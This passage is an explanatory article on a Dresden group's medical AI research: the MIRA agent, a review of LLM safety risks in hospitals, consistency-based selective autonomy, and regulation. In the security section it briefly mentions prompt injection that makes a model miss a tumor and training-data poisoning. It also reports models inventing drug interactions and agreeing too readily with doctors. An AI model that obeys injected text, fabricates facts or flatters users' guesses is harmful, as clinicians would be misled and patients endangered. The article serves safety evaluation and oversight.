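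GPT-4o may also have seen some of the records during training, which, unlike the orderly patient, would help only MIRA. Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely because access to MIMIC-IV requires registration. But OpenAI does not disclose its training data, and they accept that the results may be an upper bound. However, both of MIRA's models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

### Reactions

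By the last round of review, the referees had no further requests. One praised the study as a much-needed benchmark but said its reliance on old records from a single hospital remained a limitation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arztgespräch per Chatbot?* (2026) reported that AI models had done better than doctors in tests and that experts warned of risks and blind spots. *Nature* published MIRA alongside Google's AMIE, a conversational system. 冯's *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (2026) reported that AMIE matched 21 general practitioners at managing patients over several visits and chose treatments and tests more precisely.

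The Dresden center EKFZ for Digital Health presents MIRA as a co-pilot in its announcement, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*. The study, however, compared MIRA alone with physicians alone and did not test physicians working with MIRA.

One referee, a surgeon, doubted that anyone would turn the whole agent into a product but saw more use in parts of it, such as ordering drugs and laboratory tests or helping a doctor think through a diagnosis. The referee made an exception for the decision to operate, because a surgeon has to be personally convinced of it, but would welcome help with the paperwork for booking the operation. Ferber and colleagues now expect hospitals to begin with such narrow tasks, for example listing a patient's home medication, with a physician reviewing the result.

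## Risks the group names and the safeguards it recommends

Hospital staff already use language models at work, often without rules from their employer. *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*, the group's 2026 review in *Nature*, examines what can go wrong and who should prevent it. Clusmann led this review too, and Ferber, Gilbert, Truhn, Wiest and Kather are among its 15 authors. The 2023 review mostly considered what a chatbot might get wrong, while the new one also covers cybersecurity, regulation and psychology, and follows the risks from a model's design to its use on a ward. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, hospitals are adopting the models faster than anyone is building systems to oversee them.

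### Attackers, model errors and the habits of users

Security risks come from attackers, who can corrupt a model's training data or exploit weak hospital IT to get at patient records. Instructions hidden in a model's input can also make it miss a tumor plainly visible in a tissue sample.

Safety risks arise from the model itself, without an attacker. The best known is hallucination. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* describes models that invented drug interactions and references. A doctor who believed an invented interaction might withhold an antibiotic the patient needs. Models also tend to agree with the user. If a doctor writes that a patient's upper abdominal pain is surely gastritis, the model may elaborate on gastritis, whereas a neutral question might have led it to mention a heart attack.

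Other risks come from the way people use the models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A doctor with this bias would have taken Mrs. Smith off her cancer drug on the oncology agent's advice, without waiting for the pending biopsy report. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, would make this mistake more likely if the doctor had already suspected resistance. This bias is also more dangerous when a model agrees too readily, because the doctor may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

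*Artificial intelligence in orthopedics* cites a randomized trial in which model output influenced doctors' diagnostic reasoning in clinically meaningful ways, an influence that can help as well as harm.

The review also covers "shadow use", when staff use a model the hospital has not approved. A doctor might paste a discharge letter into a public chatbot to shorten it. The patient's data then leave the hospital, and if the summary omits an allergy, nobody can trace the error. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* describes the same problem in intensive care units, where a wrong answer can harm a patient within minutes.

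### Safeguards and the evidence for them

EKFZ for Digital Health lists the proposed safeguards without assigning each to a risk. They fit together roughly like this:

| Risk | Safeguard | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data or other interference | Secure development and careful curation of data | Developers find false or planted material before training |
| Hallucination and excessive agreement | Systematic evaluation | Testers find common errors before patients meet them |
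| Errors that appear only in daily use | Continuous monitoring | The hospital notices when performance falls |
| Unapproved use by staff | Local oversight teams with clear responsibilities | Staff know which tools they may use and whom to ask |
| Incidents that affect several hospitals | Centers that collect and detect incidents | One hospital's report can warn the others |
| Automation and confirmation bias | Human oversight | A clinician can reject the answer, if there is time to check it |

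The center cites no trials of these measures. Evaluation is the most studied, including by the group itself, but nearly all of that research uses past or simulated cases. Oscar Freyer, the review's second author, pointed out this limitation in a June 2026 talk, following a slide drawn from the MIRA study with one headed, in German, "Benchmark performance ≠ safety" (Freyer, 2026). UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reported in October that even advanced models did poorly on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine.

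*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the servers of a European university hospital and answers questions inside the EHR. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians used it mainly to summarize files, find information and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. Users sent less feedback than in the pilot, although more than half of the clinicians used the assistant at least weekly. A hospital that relies on user feedback alone would therefore miss errors, and Yuksel recommends automated monitoring as well. An approved assistant also gives staff less reason to use a public chatbot.

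Even an attentive user would miss some errors. *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* cites an evaluation in which nearly 40% of AI-written discharge summaries had potential safety problems caused by omissions. A doctor can only notice an omission by going back to the patient's file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

The other safeguards depend on human oversight, which is also the hardest to provide. Doctors must check some of the agent's work for the oversight to be real, but the agent saves no time if they have to repeat every step. The group's most developed proposal is selective autonomy, in which an agent handles only the cases where its answer appears reliable and passes the rest to a clinician.

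### An agent on the hospital's own computers

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, including Ferber, Clusmann and Kather, describe an agent they built on this principle in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026). They distinguish trust in how a hospital runs a system from trust in a particular answer.

The group ran its models on computers that the hospital controls, which requires open-weight models. Patient data stay on site, and a model does not change until the hospital decides to replace it. But running a model locally does not prevent false answers or remove anything harmful that entered the model during training.

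The agent is an adaptation of MIRA and works through 551 of MIRA's 574 cases, which cover seven diseases. Zhang and colleagues left out the 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, partly because doctors diagnose and stage that disease from images and the agent reads only text.

The best local model, Qwen-3.5, reached the correct diagnosis in 90.0% of cases. GPT-5.2, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, reached 90.7% with the same tools, a difference of about four patients. On a second set of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8%, compared with the previous best open-weight result of 70.5%.

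Keeping the data in-house reduced accuracy only slightly, but it had other drawbacks. The researchers removed MIRA's planning tool to save room in the models' limited working memory, and they excluded several candidate models, some of which could not call tools correctly. They also used powerful Nvidia processors that a small hospital is unlikely to have. Both sets of cases come from the same Boston hospital, so the results do not show how the agent would perform on another hospital's records.

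### Asking the same question five times

The agent works through the whole case five times to judge whether a particular answer can be trusted. Software then compares the meanings of the five final diagnoses across all ten pairs. The average similarity is the consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose four of five runs give a diagnosis of appendicitis and one gives diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Six of the ten pairs of runs match perfectly and score 1. If the other four pairs each score 0.5, an invented figure, the average is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.90, the case would go to a doctor.

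Zhang and colleagues compared this consistency score with the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of the diagnosis as it wrote it. They measured both by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. The consistency score reached 0.860 and the model's probabilities 0.747, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0011).

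A likely reason is that the probabilities come from a single conversation. If the agent has asked misleading questions, a wrong diagnosis can look like the natural conclusion. In a new run, the agent may ask different questions.

The researchers then took away the simulated patient's history, so that the patient made up symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, but the model's probabilities changed much less and even rose for pneumonia. The agent also used fewer words of doubt when it explained its pneumonia diagnoses, so a doctor who relied on its tone would have had no warning.

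The density of medical terms in the agent's explanations also did not reliably indicate whether they were correct. Its AUC was 0.426, so wrong explanations contained slightly more jargon than correct ones, although this difference could be chance. This matters for automation bias because readers can easily mistake an explanation full of correct terminology for a careful one.

### Which cases the agent would keep

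For the main test of selective autonomy, the researchers used GLM-4.5-Air, which was not the most accurate local model. Over its five runs, it got 499 of the 551 cases right. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent would keep 272 cases (49.4%) and diagnose 269 of them correctly, which gives the reported accuracy of 98.9%.

The remaining 279 cases, which include 49 of the 52 errors, would go to a doctor. The doctor would have half as many cases to review and would find an error in about one in six, compared with one in eleven if the agent referred every case.

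More runs make the selection stricter at the same threshold:

| Runs per case | Share of cases the agent keeps | Accuracy in those cases | Errors nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

Five runs use about five times as much computation as one. The threshold also depends on the software that compares the diagnoses. At 0.85, one program would let the agent keep 62.6% of cases and another 73.9%, without better accuracy. A hospital would therefore have to find its own threshold on its own cases, rather than copy 0.90 from the study, and check it again after every change of model.

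Three errors in 272 cases is an encouraging result, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 3.2%, so the true error rate might be as high as about one in 30. The score also covers only the diagnosis. Five runs can agree on appendicitis even if one orders the wrong antibiotic dose, so a full agent like MIRA would need a separate check on its prescriptions.

No clinicians took part in the simulated handover, so it does not show how many of the 49 deferred errors they would notice. Some clinicians might accept the agent's wrong answers or overrule its correct ones.

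### When the agent repeats its mistake

If the agent makes the same error in all five runs, the consistency score is perfect and the error passes any threshold. Even a hundred runs would not expose it, because the score measures only whether the runs agree.

Zhang and colleagues found such errors on VivaBench, a set of 990 harder cases from published reports in ten groups of specialties. In one case, an overactive parathyroid gland had raised the patient's blood calcium, but the agent consistently diagnosed multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that can also raise calcium. It chose a familiar explanation and gave too little weight to the finding that would have distinguished the two diseases. In a hospital, that patient might undergo cancer tests while the real cause, which is usually treatable, went unaddressed.

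Consistency was a weaker signal on these cases, with an AUC of 0.719. Even at the best threshold the researchers tried, the agent would have kept 32.0% of the cases and been wrong in about a tenth of those. Selective autonomy looks much safer for common emergencies than for the puzzling cases where a doctor might most want help.

Some of the stable "errors" were not mistakes. In one of the Boston cases, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, as the radiology report suggested. The hospital had recorded diverticulitis because its coding system had no code for the rarer condition. In some VivaBench cases, the agent named the emergency that had brought the patient in, while the official answer was a cause that doctors discovered days later. But the myeloma case has no such explanation.

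As a possible safeguard, Zhang and colleagues let the agent consult MedGemma, a medical language model, which criticized its list of possible diagnoses before the agent decided. Overall accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, although the critic helped somewhat with pneumonia. The experiment measured accuracy across all cases, so a critic used only on highly consistent answers might still be worth testing.

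Consistency offers little protection against attackers, since a corrupted model can give the same wrong answer every time. Such a mistake will probably recur in similar patients at every hospital that uses the model. The review's proposal for shared incident centers makes particular sense here, because each hospital might see only one odd case, while a center that collects reports could detect the pattern.

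Older patients may be at greater risk. The agent was less accurate for them than for younger adults in both Boston sets, and a first analysis suggested that a single threshold does not fully correct for this. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the cause is harder cases, poorer records or the model itself. Until the cause is known, a hospital has good reason to check accuracy by age before letting an agent keep any cases.

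Kather described selective autonomy as the group's goal in TU Dresden's *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokal betriebenen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026). He added that such systems should never take over decisions completely and that people would remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. In an announcement carried by the industry network Silicon Saxony, he compared agents to an aircraft's autopilot. The comparison fits the deferred cases better than the 272 that the agent would keep. Pilots stay in the cockpit while the autopilot flies, but selective autonomy saves time because doctors do not review some cases. The study leaves open who would be responsible for a diagnosis that no doctor had checked.

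### Rules written for products that stay the same

Gilbert, Kather and two colleagues from Dresden argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) that medical device law does not fit AI agents. According to TU Dresden's (2025) summary, lawmakers designed the current rules for products that have a narrow purpose, work under human oversight and do not change after they reach the market. An agent can take on many tasks, act with less supervision and change with each update.

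In the EU, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Software for diagnosis or treatment usually qualifies, and most of it needs an independent assessment before sale. The 2024 AI Act treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk and requires, among other things, automatic logs and human oversight. For medical devices, those duties do not apply before August 2027. A company that sold an agent like MIRA to hospitals would almost certainly have to comply with both sets of rules. But a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical purposes falls outside device law, even if a doctor asks it about a patient. This helps explain how AI can be common in hospitals when, as the 2026 review found, only a small proportion of systems have formal approval as medical devices.

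The argument about change is weaker than the one about breadth. Regulators have begun to deal with updates, and Zhang and colleagues cite American guidance that lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes. An on-premise model can also stay fixed for as long as the hospital wants. Testing an agent that can choose among tens of thousands of actions is much harder, because no study can cover every combination.

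Freyer and colleagues propose regulatory reform in stages, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*. Regulators would first use "enforcement discretion", choosing not to enforce some requirements. Voluntary alternative routes to approval would follow. Eventually, agents would face rules like those for medical professionals and have to demonstrate safe performance.

A hospital could treat an agent like a young doctor, who gains independence gradually under supervision. It would review all of the agent's cases at first, then raise the share the agent handles without review as results come in. The comparison is limited because a model's error can affect every hospital that has installed it, not just one doctor's patients. Relaxing enforcement first is also risky if oversight already lags behind use, so the continuous monitoring Gilbert demands would have to begin at the same time.

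### Kather's case against slowing AI development

When TU Dresden announced the on-premise agent in September 2026, Kather also rejected calls to slow down AI development. He said slowing down would be the wrong direction because medicine is only at the beginning and patients have hardly benefited so far.

Calls for a slowdown mostly concern the most powerful general-purpose models. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control, and that safety research and regulation needed time to catch up. The group's review describes a similar gap in hospitals but recommends better oversight rather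 than a pause.

Kather's position is consistent if development and clinical use can proceed at different speeds. In an interview with TU Dresden (2023), he said that it takes many years to bring research into the clinic, and that this is right for the sake of patients. Keeping development and use separate worked well for image classifiers, which reached doctors only after someone had built them into a product. It is harder with general language models, because doctors can open a new one on their phones the day it is released.

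Kather also has a financial interest in the field. In his talk slides, *Guidelines for AI in Oncology* (Kather, 2026), he disclosed shares in three German companies, including StratifAI, and an advisory role at Bioptimus, a French company that builds AI models for biology. This does not make his argument wrong, and delay harms patients if better models would prevent missed diagnoses. But Zhang and colleagues still call for prospective studies and bias audits of their agent, and pausing the training of more powerful models would not delay either.
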